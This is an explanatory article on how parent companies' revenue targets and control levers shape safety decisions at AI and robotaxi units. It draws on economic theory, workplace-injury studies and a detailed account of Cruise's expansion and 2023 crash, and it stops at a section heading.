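# Parent company commercial targets and safety decisions inside AI subsidiaries

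## How a larger company holds power over an AI unit

Many organisations that build AI systems depend on a larger company for money, computing power or customers. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, which ran robotaxis (driverless taxis). Alphabet, the parent of Google, controls the robotaxi company Waymo and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic. Companies that spend on this scale usually have stated commercial targets for revenue, profit, users, launch dates or market share. The AI units they fund have to make safety decisions about whether and when to release a system, what to test first, and what to tell regulators about its risks.

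A parent company's commercial targets can conflict with safety decisions at its AI unit. Suppose the unit has promised to launch in three weeks, but its engineers have run only two thirds of the planned tests and want two more months. The parent has told its own shareholders to expect revenue this year. The unit's chief executive usually has the formal authority to decide. But the parent may have chosen the directors who appointed that executive, and its finance department may control the unit's budget for next year. How freely the executive can decide depends on how the two companies are tied together.

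### Divisions, subsidiaries and independent companies

A division is part of the parent company. It has no shareholders of its own, and its head reports to the parent's executives like any other senior manager. Google DeepMind works this way. Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI group, in 2023.

A subsidiary is a separate legal company that a parent controls. If the parent holds every share, as Amazon does with the robotaxi company Zoox, it can choose all the directors, and there are no outside shareholders to object. If it holds only most of the shares, it still has control, but other investors have money at stake. GM, for example, owned 80% of Cruise, and Honda and Microsoft were among the other investors. Waymo is another example, since Alphabet has let outside investors buy in since 2020.

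OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies with strategic investors, not subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Strategic investors put in money partly for business reasons, such as selling computing or using the models. Microsoft took a 27% stake when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control (Nolan, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, 2025). Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Shortly before the listing, EconoTimes reported that Amazon was projected to hold 14.7% of Anthropic afterward and Google 13.7% (*Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Amazon's and Google's shares generally carry no votes.

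xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has changed category. SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired it with effect from 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In July it took the name SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. Anthropic, which buys computing from SpaceX, names SpaceXAI as a subsidiary in its own prospectus, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*. The purchase moved xAI under a new parent without moving it out of Musk's hands, since he controlled both companies beforehand.

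### The levers of power

A parent company's most visible means of control is its votes and board seats. Mathews (2024), in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to…*, described a seven-member Cruise board on which GM executives held four seats and GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, was chair. A board's power lies in approving plans and budgets and choosing who decides on releases. It seldom decides on a particular release itself.

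At SpaceX, Elon Musk holds nearly all of this power. He had 85.1% of the votes before the company's listing in June 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. They accounted for about 87% of all votes in October, based on the share counts in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026). So if people inside xAI disagree about a release, there is no obvious authority above Musk to whom they can appeal.

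The annual budget is a less visible source of power. GM put more than $10 billion into Cruise over eight years, and a unit that relies so heavily on one funder can't easily find another. Investors in an independent company can also attach conditions to their money. Nolan reported that some of OpenAI's investors, including SoftBank, had made part of their promised funding depend on the 2025 restructuring. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that contracts Anthropic published with its listing documents let Google tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets.

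A parent company that can hire and dismiss a subsidiary's chief executive may never need to give an order about safety. Dan Ammann, who ran Cruise from 2019, argued with Barra over when Cruise should sell shares to the public. He left at the end of 2021, and the co-founder Kyle Vogt took over. Within two months Cruise was putting its cars on the road in San Francisco. The quarrel that Mathews confirmed was about the share sale, so it doesn't show that GM replaced Ammann to get a faster launch. But any later chief executive of Cruise would have known that Ammann left after disagreeing with Barra.

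Computing supply matters most for companies that train large models, because they can't train or sell anything without it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to pay Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. It owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, though payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver. The Amazon commitment runs to April 2036, according to *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026). Having several suppliers is safer than having one, since none of them can shut the company down alone. But Anthropic needs steady revenue to pay a fixed bill of this size, and a delayed model brings in none, so it faces pressure to release models sooner even if nobody at Google or Amazon asks it to.

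Rights to an AI unit's technology can give a larger company control over part of a safety decision. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including the key technical details of its production models but not of models that count as research. OpenAI can choose not to put a model in its own products, but that choice has less effect if a partner has the right to put the same model in other products.

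A larger company can control an AI unit's access to customers, which is the source of power people are most likely to overlook. Cloud marketplaces are online shops in which Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell other firms' software alongside their own. They brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The marketplace bills the customer, takes a fee and passes on the rest. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic wrote in its filing that the three companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

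An investor's financial interest in an AI company is separate from its means of influencing the company. Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holding in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fortune (2026). Those gains give Amazon a strong reason to care how fast Anthropic grows, but they do not give it a vote.

### Who holds what

| AI unit and date | Type | Votes and board | Money and chief executive | Computing, technology and customers |
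| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise, May 2024 | Partly owned subsidiary of GM | GM held 80% of the shares; its executives had four of seven board seats | GM provided most of the money and put its own legal chief in as co-president, as Mathews reported | GM built the cars |
| Waymo, since 2020 | Partly owned subsidiary of Alphabet | Alphabet has the majority; outside investors hold the rest | Alphabet can replace the leadership through the board; outside investors are a second source of money | Google, another Alphabet subsidiary, can supply computing |
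| Zoox, since 2020 | Wholly owned subsidiary of Amazon | Amazon holds all the shares | Amazon sets the budget and can replace the chief executive | Amazon controls the technology through its ownership |
| Google DeepMind, since 2023 | Division of Google | No outside shareholders of its own | Google sets the budget and appoints the head | Google owns the data centres and the products that carry the models |
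| xAI (now SpaceXAI), autumn 2026 | Subsidiary of SpaceX | Musk can elect the whole SpaceX board, according to SpaceX | SpaceX, with Musk as chief executive, controls both | SpaceX sells computing to Anthropic, a rival of xAI, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Independent, with strategic investors | The OpenAI Foundation has control; Microsoft took 27% | Some investors made funding depend on the restructuring, as Nolan reported | Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply cloud computing but kept technology rights to 2032 |
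| Anthropic, November 2026 | Independent, with strategic investors | Amazon (14.7%) and Google (13.7%) generally have no votes | Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets, as Rijo found | At least $276.2 billion owed to three cloud companies, which also bring in about 44% of revenue |

Anthropic's row leaves out the people who hold the votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors, and a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The xAI row may soon be out of date, because SpaceX disclosed in its autumn report that it was evaluating a combination with Tesla, Musk's car company.

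Larger companies hold very different kinds of power over subsidiaries and independent AI companies. GM could have dismissed Cruise's management at any time. Amazon and Google can't do that to Anthropic, but Anthropic would struggle to operate for long if both stopped supplying it. Voting rights alone therefore seem to understate the power these investors have over Anthropic.

A parent company can also hold power without using it. GM had full formal control of Cruise but for years mostly left it alone, trusting Cruise's managers with daily operations, legal affairs and relations with regulators. That ended after October 2023, when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian and California suspended the company's driverless permit. Within months, with no change in ownership, GM had replaced nearly all of Cruise's management, laid off about 900 people and cut the annual budget by $1 billion.

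### How to tell whether a target changed a safety decision

An AI unit can have a demanding parent and a bad safety record without one having caused the other. Demonstrating causation requires establishing four links.

1. The target existed. Somebody set a goal for revenue, a launch date or something similar, before the decision.
2. The people who made the safety decision felt it. They knew of the target and had reason to care whether the unit met it.
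3. The decision changed. The unit dropped a test, moved a date, enlarged a fleet or told a regulator less than it had planned to.
4. Without the target, the decision would have gone otherwise.

Evidence that the target exists and affects people's thinking shows pressure, but showing influence requires evidence for all four links. Plenty of writing on this subject shows only pressure.

Companies often announce their targets to investors, although some targets are kept from the public, as the blacked-out figures in the Anthropic contracts show. Staff can report whether they felt pressure from a target. One former Cruise employee told Mathews of a constant undertone in the company: "GM expects us to produce. We have to get on the road." Managers may also guess what the parent wants and act on that guess without being instructed, which would leave no memo as evidence.

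Showing that a decision changed is much harder because it requires knowing what the unit had planned. If a company planned six months of testing and ran four, outsiders see only the four months. The original plan and launch criteria are normally confidential, and sometimes nobody writes the reasoning down. A former Cruise employee claimed that Vogt was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night" in 2023.

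Former Cruise workers also disagree. One former employee told Mathews that the vehicles "were not ready" and that staff had said so at the time. Another called them "thoroughly tested" when the paid service began in 2022, after billions of simulated miles, trials on private roads and tens of thousands of miles with human drivers. These accounts may be compatible, since a fleet can be ready for a small launch and unready for a large one. But they don't establish whether anyone lowered a standard. Mathews interviewed 11 former employees and contract workers from a company of almost 4,000, and people who agree to talk to a reporter after a disaster may not be typical of the rest. The law firm that investigated the crash wanted to interview two of the operators, but Cruise had already laid them off.

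No document can directly show what would have happened without the revenue target. Cruise had several reasons to hurry that did not depend on GM's goals. The employee who described the pressure from GM also complained that Waymo was better. Vogt spoke at almost every company meeting about people killed by drunk drivers, and a founder who believes that each month of delay leads to more deaths will push for expansion whoever owns the company. Employees held stock awards that would be worth more if Cruise grew. A parent that wants growth may also choose a chief executive who already wants it. In that case, the parent shaped the decision through the appointment, and the revenue target might have made little difference.

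Comparing the same unit before and after its parent relaxed a target, or two similar units under different amounts of pressure, can help show how a target affects safety. Cruise seems to offer a before-and-after comparison, but too much else changed at the same time. After the crash, GM slowed the expansion, and Cruise gave its new chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, a veto over every step of the rollout. Cruise had also lost its permit and its chief executive, and federal investigators were looking into its cars. Any of these could have made the company more careful, with or without a softer target. It is hard to show that a parent made its unit safer for the same reason, and GM should not get credit for caution that regulators had already forced on it.

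The best evidence that a parent company's commercial target affected a safety decision would be either a dated internal document in which a manager cites the target as the reason for dropping a test, or a contract that pays out only on launch, together with a record of what the unit did as the deadline approached. Such internal documents tend to become public through investigations and lawsuits after something has gone wrong, so outsiders know far more about launches that ended badly than about launches that were quietly postponed.

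## Why a revenue target can reduce work on safety

A revenue target can reduce safety work at an AI unit even if nobody at the parent company wants it to. The standard economic explanation comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which studies jobs with several parts, some of which the employer can measure well and others badly or not at all. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests didn't cover. This can happen even with teachers who enjoy their work. Time and attention are limited, so when one part of the job earns a bonus, teachers give up some of it for every hour they spend on the other parts.

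Product launches and quarterly revenue are easy to measure at an AI subsidiary. Safety work is harder to measure because much of its value lies in accidents that don't happen. An executive who reads that there were no accidents this year can't tell whether that was due to careful testing or good luck.

### A worked example

Suppose the head of an AI unit divides effort between launching (e1) and safety (e2). The effort has a cost:

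½(e1² + e2²) + k·e1·e2

The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is harder than the last. The number k measures how much the two tasks compete. If k is positive, more work on the launch makes safety work harder, for example because both need the same engineers in the same weeks.

The manager gains b1 for each unit of launch effort and b2 for each unit of safety effort. Neither has to be money. Professional pride and the fear of causing an accident both belong in b2. The manager keeps adding effort to each task until the last bit costs as much as it brings in, which gives two equations:

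b1 = e1 + k·e2

b2 = e2 + k·e1

Solving them gives the amount of each kind of work:

e1 = (b1 − k·b2)/(1 − k²)

e2 = (b2 − k·b1)/(1 − k²)

In the formula, a larger launch reward b1 reduces safety effort. The following results use k = 0.5 and hold b2 fixed at 0.6.

| Launch reward (b1) | Launch effort (e1) | Safety effort (e2) | Total effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
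| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 1.07 |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

Raising the launch reward from 0.4 to 1.0 cuts safety effort by three quarters, from 0.53 to 0.13, even though the reward for safety stays the same. Total effort rises, so the unit would look busier and more productive to the parent. The numbers are invented, so only the direction of the change is meaningful.

The parent could restore the old level of safety effort by also raising b2 to 0.9, but only if it can measure safety effort. If it can't, the only other change it can make to pay is to reward launching less. With the costs above, and a launch that the parent can measure perfectly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward is B1 − k·B2, where B1 and B2 are what a unit of launch effort and a unit of safety effort are worth to the parent. If both are worth 1, the parent should pay only 0.5 for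 launching. If safety is worth more than twice as much as launching, the formula gives a negative number, and the parent shouldn't reward launches at all.

B2 includes only the harm that the parent would suffer. It leaves out harm to strangers who never sue, and harm that the parent doesn't have to pay for because of the subsidiary's limited liability. So a parent could follow the formula exactly and still reward launches more than is good for the public.

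The paper's most extreme result is about a homeowner who hires a contractor for remodelling. The homeowner can easily check whether the work finished on time, but can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the contractor can shift attention freely between speed and these qualities, and the job is worthless without them, then any bonus for finishing on time, however small, leads the contractor to focus entirely on speed. The homeowner therefore does best with a flat fee. A payment that an AI unit receives only on launch is a large bonus of this kind.

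### When the result reverses

The example assumes that one person chooses how to work, once, and that rewards rise in a straight line with effort. Its most important assumption is that the two tasks compete, with k between 0 and 1. In a real organisation, k depends partly on what the parent supplies along with the target. A fixed staff and a fixed launch date make k high. If the parent also pays for a separate testing team with its own computing resources, k may fall close to zero, and then the launch reward hardly affects safety work.

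k can even be negative, when work on one task makes the other easier. Engineers who build a driving simulator to get a robotaxi ready for market can use it to look for dangerous faults too. With k = −0.5, raising b1 from 0.4 to 1.0 increases safety effort from 1.07 to 1.47.

The result also reverses if safety helps sales enough. Suppose each unit of safety effort adds s units to the launch result that the parent rewards, because customers prefer a reliable product. Safety effort then becomes (b2 + (s − k)·b1)/(1 − k²), and a higher launch reward increases it whenever s is greater than k. That condition seems plausible for safety that customers notice, such as a car that brakes smoothly or a model that doesn't delete files. It is much less plausible for a test of whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, because few customers would pay more for a model that had been tested this way.

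Accidents that are damaging and quickly visible raise b2. That increases safety effort, but a bigger launch reward will still reduce it. A bigger reward increases safety effort only if the manager's expected loss from an accident also rises, by more than k times the increase in the reward. In the example, b2 would have to rise above 0.9 as b1 went from 0.4 to 1.0. A larger launch can have this effect, since an accident would hurt more people and the manager would be blamed for more. But if the accident comes three years later, after the manager has collected the bonus and left, it adds little to b2.

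Holmstrom and Milgrom proposed putting hard-to-measure tasks in one job and easy-to-measure tasks in another, and offering strong rewards only in the second. An AI unit could follow this by paying its testers a flat salary that doesn't depend on launch dates. But Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged that factory workers on piece rates can still trade care for speed within a single task. Similarly, separate testers can check a finished model, but they can't control how carefully other people build it. The testers also need the power to delay a launch, or the launch team will go ahead without them.

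### Competing for the parent's money

A parent company controls budgets as well as pay, and its units compete for next year's budget. *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (Stein, 1997) models a company's headquarters as an investor that, unlike a bank, can take money from one project and give it to another. Stein called this "winner-picking". It can create value even when the company can't raise more money, because the money it already has goes to better projects.

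Stein's model matters for safety, although it isn't about safety, because headquarters can assess revenue more easily than safety work when it chooses which units to fund. Suppose two units ask for the same $1 billion in November. One launched in September and has paying customers. The other has spent those months testing and has a list of faults that its engineers found and fixed. Headquarters can check the first unit's revenue against its forecast. It has no comparable way to value the fixed faults, and a long list may make the second unit look like the weaker bet. Managers who expect this have a reason to launch before the budget round and postpone work that pays off later. Competition for funding therefore raises b1 without anyone changing a contract. This is an inference from the theory, not a measured effect.

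Other economists doubt that headquarters so reliably funds the best divisions. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, Scharfstein and Stein modelled managers who lobby for resources. In their model, headquarters placates these managers with larger budgets, and stronger divisions tend to subsidise weaker ones. A unit that can get money this way has less need for early results, although its managers spend their effort on lobbying. Dai, Giroud and colleagues, in *A Q Theory of Internal Capital Markets*, add that budgets depend on a division's risk as well as its productivity, and that a parent short of cash may spin off a productive division. If headquarters understands the risk of an accident, competition for money could favour the more careful unit. But it may well not understand that risk when its main source of information is the unit that wants the money.

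### Evidence from other industries

Most of the statistical evidence concerns workplace injuries in the United States, where many employers have to keep a log of them. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) tests the situation closest to a revenue target. Financial analysts forecast the quarterly earnings of listed companies, and investors can push down a company's share price after even a small miss. eBay's share price fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent below the forecast, according to *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel's summary of their paper.

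Caskey and Ozel looked at companies that met the earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents, reasoning that these had most likely pushed to reach it. They matched each parent company to injury records from the individual workplaces it owned, so they could compare pressure on the parent with injuries at those workplaces. The sample covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 2002 to 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The median workplace had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees if its parent had just made the forecast and 3.69 otherwise. After controlling for other differences, Caskey and Ozel found that the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher when the parent had just made the forecast, which they summarize as roughly 12%.

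Caskey and Ozel found signs of two causes of injuries at companies that just made their forecasts. At these companies, 10% more output per employee went with about 1% more injuries, compared with other companies. Injuries also rose where these companies cut discretionary spending. Companies don't report safety spending separately, so they couldn't show that safety budgets had shrunk.

They also had to infer the pressure from whether a company barely met its forecast. A company that pushed just as hard but missed by a cent went into the comparison group, which probably makes the measured gap too small. On the other hand, companies that barely meet their forecasts may differ from others in ways the controls don't capture, such as having worse managers.

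The study found a smaller gap where an injury costs the company more, which corresponds to a higher b2 in the multitask model. Among companies that just made their forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower where unions were strong, and 4.8% lower in states where employers pay high premiums for injury insurance. Rates were also lower at companies that depended on government contracts, which governments often deny to bidders with poor safety records.

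Attention from financial markets can also improve safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang found in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, invested more in safety, and more often included safety clauses in their chief executives' pay contracts. Analysts seem to create pressure through their forecasts and also provide some of the scrutiny that offsets it.

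#### Money and the reward for output

A parent that sets a revenue target usually provides money as well, and the two can have opposite effects on safety. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied the link between company finances and workplace injuries, using 43,721 yearly records from 25,380 workplaces owned by 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. Their main estimate compares each workplace with itself over time, so it relies on workplaces that appear more than once. When a parent's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between companies), the injury rate the next year was 5.6% higher, and the rate of injuries serious enough to cause a lost day of work was 6.5% higher. The paper's introduction gives these figures as percentage points, but its calculations show that they are percentages of the average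 rate.

Earlier debt predicted injuries while later debt did not, which counts against the idea that injuries were causing the debt. It doesn't prove that the debt caused the injuries either, and Cohn and Wardlaw say so. They therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injuries fell at companies that had such profits.
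- In 2008 companies with a lot of debt falling due could not easily replace it. Their injuries rose.
- Oil prices went from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008. When prices were higher, injuries fell at workplaces that oil producers owned but that had nothing to do with oil.

The effects are 8.7%, 11.9% and 8.4% when scaled to a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, which makes them look large. The tax holiday gave the average affected company only about 28% of that much cash, so the measured drop was closer to 2.4%. The tests also differ in quality. The two groups of companies in the 2008 test were already following different trends before the crisis. The oil test covers only 19 oil companies, but it is the most relevant to parent companies and their units because it suggests that cash earned in one business affects safety in another. In comparisons of workplaces within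 the same industry, the tax estimate kept its size but lost statistical significance in one of two models.

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used changes in world metal prices, which individual American mines don't control, to separate the effect of having more money from the effect of extra output being worth more. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially, even though the mine was earning more. The output lost to each hour of safety work was now worth more. When price changes brought in cash without making extra output more valuable, injuries fell. The value of extra output generally had the stronger effect. This suggests that a parent's funding can make an AI subsidiary safer while the target attached to the funding makes it less safe.

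Control by financiers can also harm safety. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its creditors gain a say in how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse after creditors gained this control, and attributed the change to pressure to cut costs.

#### A change of owner that made workplaces safer

Private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit some years later. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that workplace safety improved after these buyouts, which should be among the worst cases if profit-seeking control were enough to damage safety. The study covered 395 workplaces of 114 listed American companies bought between 1997 and 2007. It matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same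 industry, and compared the four years before the buyout with the four years after.

Injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% relative to the matched workplaces. The drop began in the second year and lasted at least through the fourth. Underreporting doesn't seem to explain it, since government inspectors also found fewer violations on surprise visits. Employment fell by about 13%, but the cuts were larger in the safer workplaces, so the buyers did not reduce injuries simply by eliminating dangerous jobs.

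Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more data on operations, sometimes including injuries, and accepted lower profits for a while. One said of accepting lower profits that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". The data partly support this account. Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed before the buyout and whose shareholders had traded often. The researchers found no clear change after buyouts of companies that were already private, though that sample had only 108 workplaces. Injuries also fell less where the buyout added more debt, which agrees with Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier result.

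Private equity firms may choose to buy companies that are easy to improve, which could explain some of the decline. The decline had no link to new directors on the board and was smaller where the owners replaced the chief executive, so it is unclear which of the owner's actions made the difference. Still, the study is good evidence that a demanding owner does not always make a company less safe. How soon the owner wants results and whether it measures safety may matter more than how demanding it is.

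Two other studies look at the parent's role directly. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* found that after an inspection at one site, serious injuries fell by 7.7% at the same company's other sites in the region. It detected no such effect at other companies, so the lesson seems to have spread through the parent. A 2020 study by Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, summarised in UCLA Anderson Review, found that workplaces that headquarters staff could reach easily had fewer violations in normal times, but more when there was pressure to meet earnings forecasts.

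### Applying this to AI units

Engineers at an AI unit, like miners and factory workers, have limited time, and a launch date can take time from testing just as a production quota takes time from maintenance. Most of these units also have listed parents or investors that face earnings pressure, including GM, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft.

The size of the effects in factories doesn't carry over to AI, mainly because workplace injuries are unusually easy to count. Bloomberg Government's *Workplace Injuries Plunge After Enforcement, Culture Shift* (2026) gives the official American total for 2024 as 2.5 million nonfatal cases. The injured worker and the workplace are known, and an inspector can ask to see the log. Robotaxi collisions are similarly easy to count. But if a chatbot gives somebody dangerous advice, or a model helps a criminal write malicious code, the developer may never find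 out. This weakens the link between careless work and any penalty for the manager, so b2 is lower. The multitask model then predicts less safety work from the start, and a smaller launch reward is enough to reduce it to zero. That suggests a larger problem in AI than in factories, but nobody can check this with the same methods while so much of the harm goes uncounted.

Workplace injuries and harm from AI also differ in who gets hurt. A company pays for part of the harm to its own workers, because people want higher wages for dangerous jobs and injuries interrupt production. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated the total cost to the company at about $99,000 per injury, but cautioned against relying too heavily on that figure. Many of the people an AI system might hurt have no contract with the company that built it. Toxic emissions are a better comparison because they also harm outsiders. A 2022 study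 cited in UCLA Anderson Review's survey of the research found that American companies released 15% more toxins when they narrowly met their earnings forecasts.

Injury studies also provide little evidence about rare disasters. Nearly all the cases in their data are sprains, cuts and falls, and a company can be good at preventing those while neglecting a valve whose failure could destroy the plant. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. Cohn and colleagues recount that investigators found managers, under intense pressure to cut costs, had removed funding to replace a pressure valve from the draft budget in each of the two previous years. The old valve then failed and contributed to the explosion. A yearly injury count would not have revealed this risk, and an AI unit that tracks only its frequent, minor failures could miss a serious one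 in the same way.

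## Revenue targets and the expansion of Cruise

In October 2021, eight months before Cruise first charged for a driverless ride, GM told investors that it would double its annual revenue from about $140 billion by the end of the decade, according to General Motors' *GM Details Plan to Double its Revenue, Drive Even Higher Margins* (2021). Its financial targets included Cruise, with "the potential to deliver $50 billion in revenue annually", which would be more than a third of the planned increase.

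Barra's letter to shareholders in February 2022, when Cruise opened its San Francisco service to the public, omitted the word "potential". She wrote that the opening brought Cruise closer to "generating $50 billion in annual revenue by the end of the decade", Fortune (2022) reported.

Vogt stated the nearer target, $1 billion in revenue by 2025, at a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2022. Jin reported for Reuters that this was half of what GM was then investing in Cruise each year. It isn't clear whether Vogt proposed the number or GM asked for it, but by the summer of 2023 GM publicly supported it. GM's finance chief, Paul Jacobson, told another investor conference that Cruise had "not backed off the billion dollars in 2025", according to EV inFocus. He admitted that many people were sceptical, and added that "it is time to start putting up the numbers".

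The third target is less certain. One person told Mathews that Cruise had an internal goal of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023. That could mean revenue earned over the whole year or the yearly rate Cruise hoped to reach by December.

### What the targets meant for the fleet

A robotaxi company earns money when its cars carry passengers, so a revenue target is nearly a target for the number of cars on the road. Cruise had about 950 vehicles with its driving system in late 2023. To bring in $150 million a year, each would have had to earn about $430 every day. At that rate, Cruise would have needed more than 6,000 cars to bring in $1 billion a year and over 300,000 to bring in $50 billion. The 70 cars it ran at busy times in September 2022 would have earned about $11 million a year at that rate.

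These figures are rough because some of the 950 cars were not carrying paying passengers. The others would have had to earn more than $430 a day each, and at that higher rate Cruise would have needed fewer cars to reach the later targets. The figures still show roughly how fast Cruise had to grow. It was also spending about $2 billion a year, so even $1 billion in revenue would have left it far from breaking even unless costs fell a lot. Jacobson said they were falling, and promised investors "a different trajectory over the next 4-6 quarters".

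Cruise's cars came off the road in October 2023, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise could reach the 2025 target, as Fortune (2024) reported.

### From launch to expansion

Dan Ammann, whom Vogt replaced as chief executive, presented Cruise's plans for "rapid scaling" at the investor event where GM announced the $50 billion figure, and there is no sign that he had wanted a slower launch. GM's ties with Cruise's senior managers did become closer after he left, according to two people who spoke to Mathews.

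Cruise's staff began taking rides with nobody at the wheel in November 2021. They had completed more than 600 trips and 20,000 miles by the time the public could join, according to IHS Markit's *Backed by focused synergies, Mary Barra confident of General Motors' "electric" turnaround*. The opening also committed the investor SoftBank to put in another $1.35 billion. Cruise started charging in June 2022. (Mathews dates the paid service to February, but Cruise's own investigators and Reuters both give June.)

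By September Cruise was running up to 70 driverless cars at once in San Francisco, and Vogt planned to double or triple that by the end of the year, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Mathews still counted 70 there at the end of 2022, so Cruise seems to have missed this goal. Gizmodo quoted Vogt as saying that the question was "no longer whether the tech works" but which city would come next.

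In 2023 he became "laser-focused on scale", in Mathews' words. By October Cruise had limited services in Phoenix, Austin, Houston, Dallas and Miami, and was preparing for Nashville, Japan and Dubai.

Some staff thought Cruise was expanding too fast. One former employee said the cars "were not ready" and pointed to the number of "unwanted public interactions" in Cruise's incident database. Cars froze in the middle of four-way stops, or stopped when an emergency vehicle went past. They also had trouble detecting objects close to the ground, and staff joked that one might run over the mayor's cat. A second former employee thought Cruise was getting close but had launched "a little bit too early". City officials also complained that stalled cars were blocking traffic.

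The former employee who defended the testing told Mathews that, after the 2022 launch, small problems were enough for Cruise to cut the number of cars or stop the whole fleet. If that's right, Cruise was quite cautious when it had few cars and little revenue to lose. This account also gives a standard for judging what Cruise did in October 2023.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9.29 p.m. a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in central San Francisco. A woman was crossing the street ahead of them against a red signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan.

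The following sequence comes from detailed notes that the software engineer Dan Luu published on the later investigation. The notes include a timeline from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired.

1. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Its driver later fled.
2. Just under a second after that, the Cruise car's software stopped tracking her.
3. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. The car sent its first braking and steering commands about half a second after she landed.
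4. It hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, having slowed by only half a mile per hour, and came to a stop.
5. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. After a side impact the car was designed to pull over instead of staying where it was, so it set off again with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.
6. One wheel was spinning against her leg, which the car detected as a faulty wheel-speed sensor. It stopped for that reason. Otherwise it could have gone on looking for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet.

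A mapping error made things worse, as the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. Firefighters used heavy rescue tools to free the woman, who survived with serious injuries. Cruise later paid her between $8 million and $12 million, according to Mathews.

Cruise maintains that its car could not have avoided hitting her. Luu asked a former industry executive, who guessed that most human drivers would have stopped when they saw the Nissan hit somebody in the next lane. Luu guessed that most would at least have slowed down. Neither had tested this. It is much clearer that the dragging was avoidable, because Cruise later told regulators that a software update would have kept the car still.

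### The refusal to ground the fleet

At 12.40 p.m. the next day, Cruise's engineers showed senior managers a chart of the car's movements. The safety and engineering teams asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until its cars could better detect people underneath them or just outside the area closest to them. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, refused. They argued that the cars' overall record didn't justify a shutdown, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", a very rare combination of events.

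This was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. That was a good record, but five million miles is too few to show much about rare and severe failures. The engineers had also found a specific fault in software that the whole fleet used, so a Cruise car might have dragged another person trapped under it for the full 100 feet.

Cruise kept its driverless cars running in San Francisco for three more weeks after its worst crash, although it had once stopped its fleet over small problems. Nobody is on record as mentioning revenue in the decision, but stopping had become far more expensive than it was then.

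### What Cruise left out

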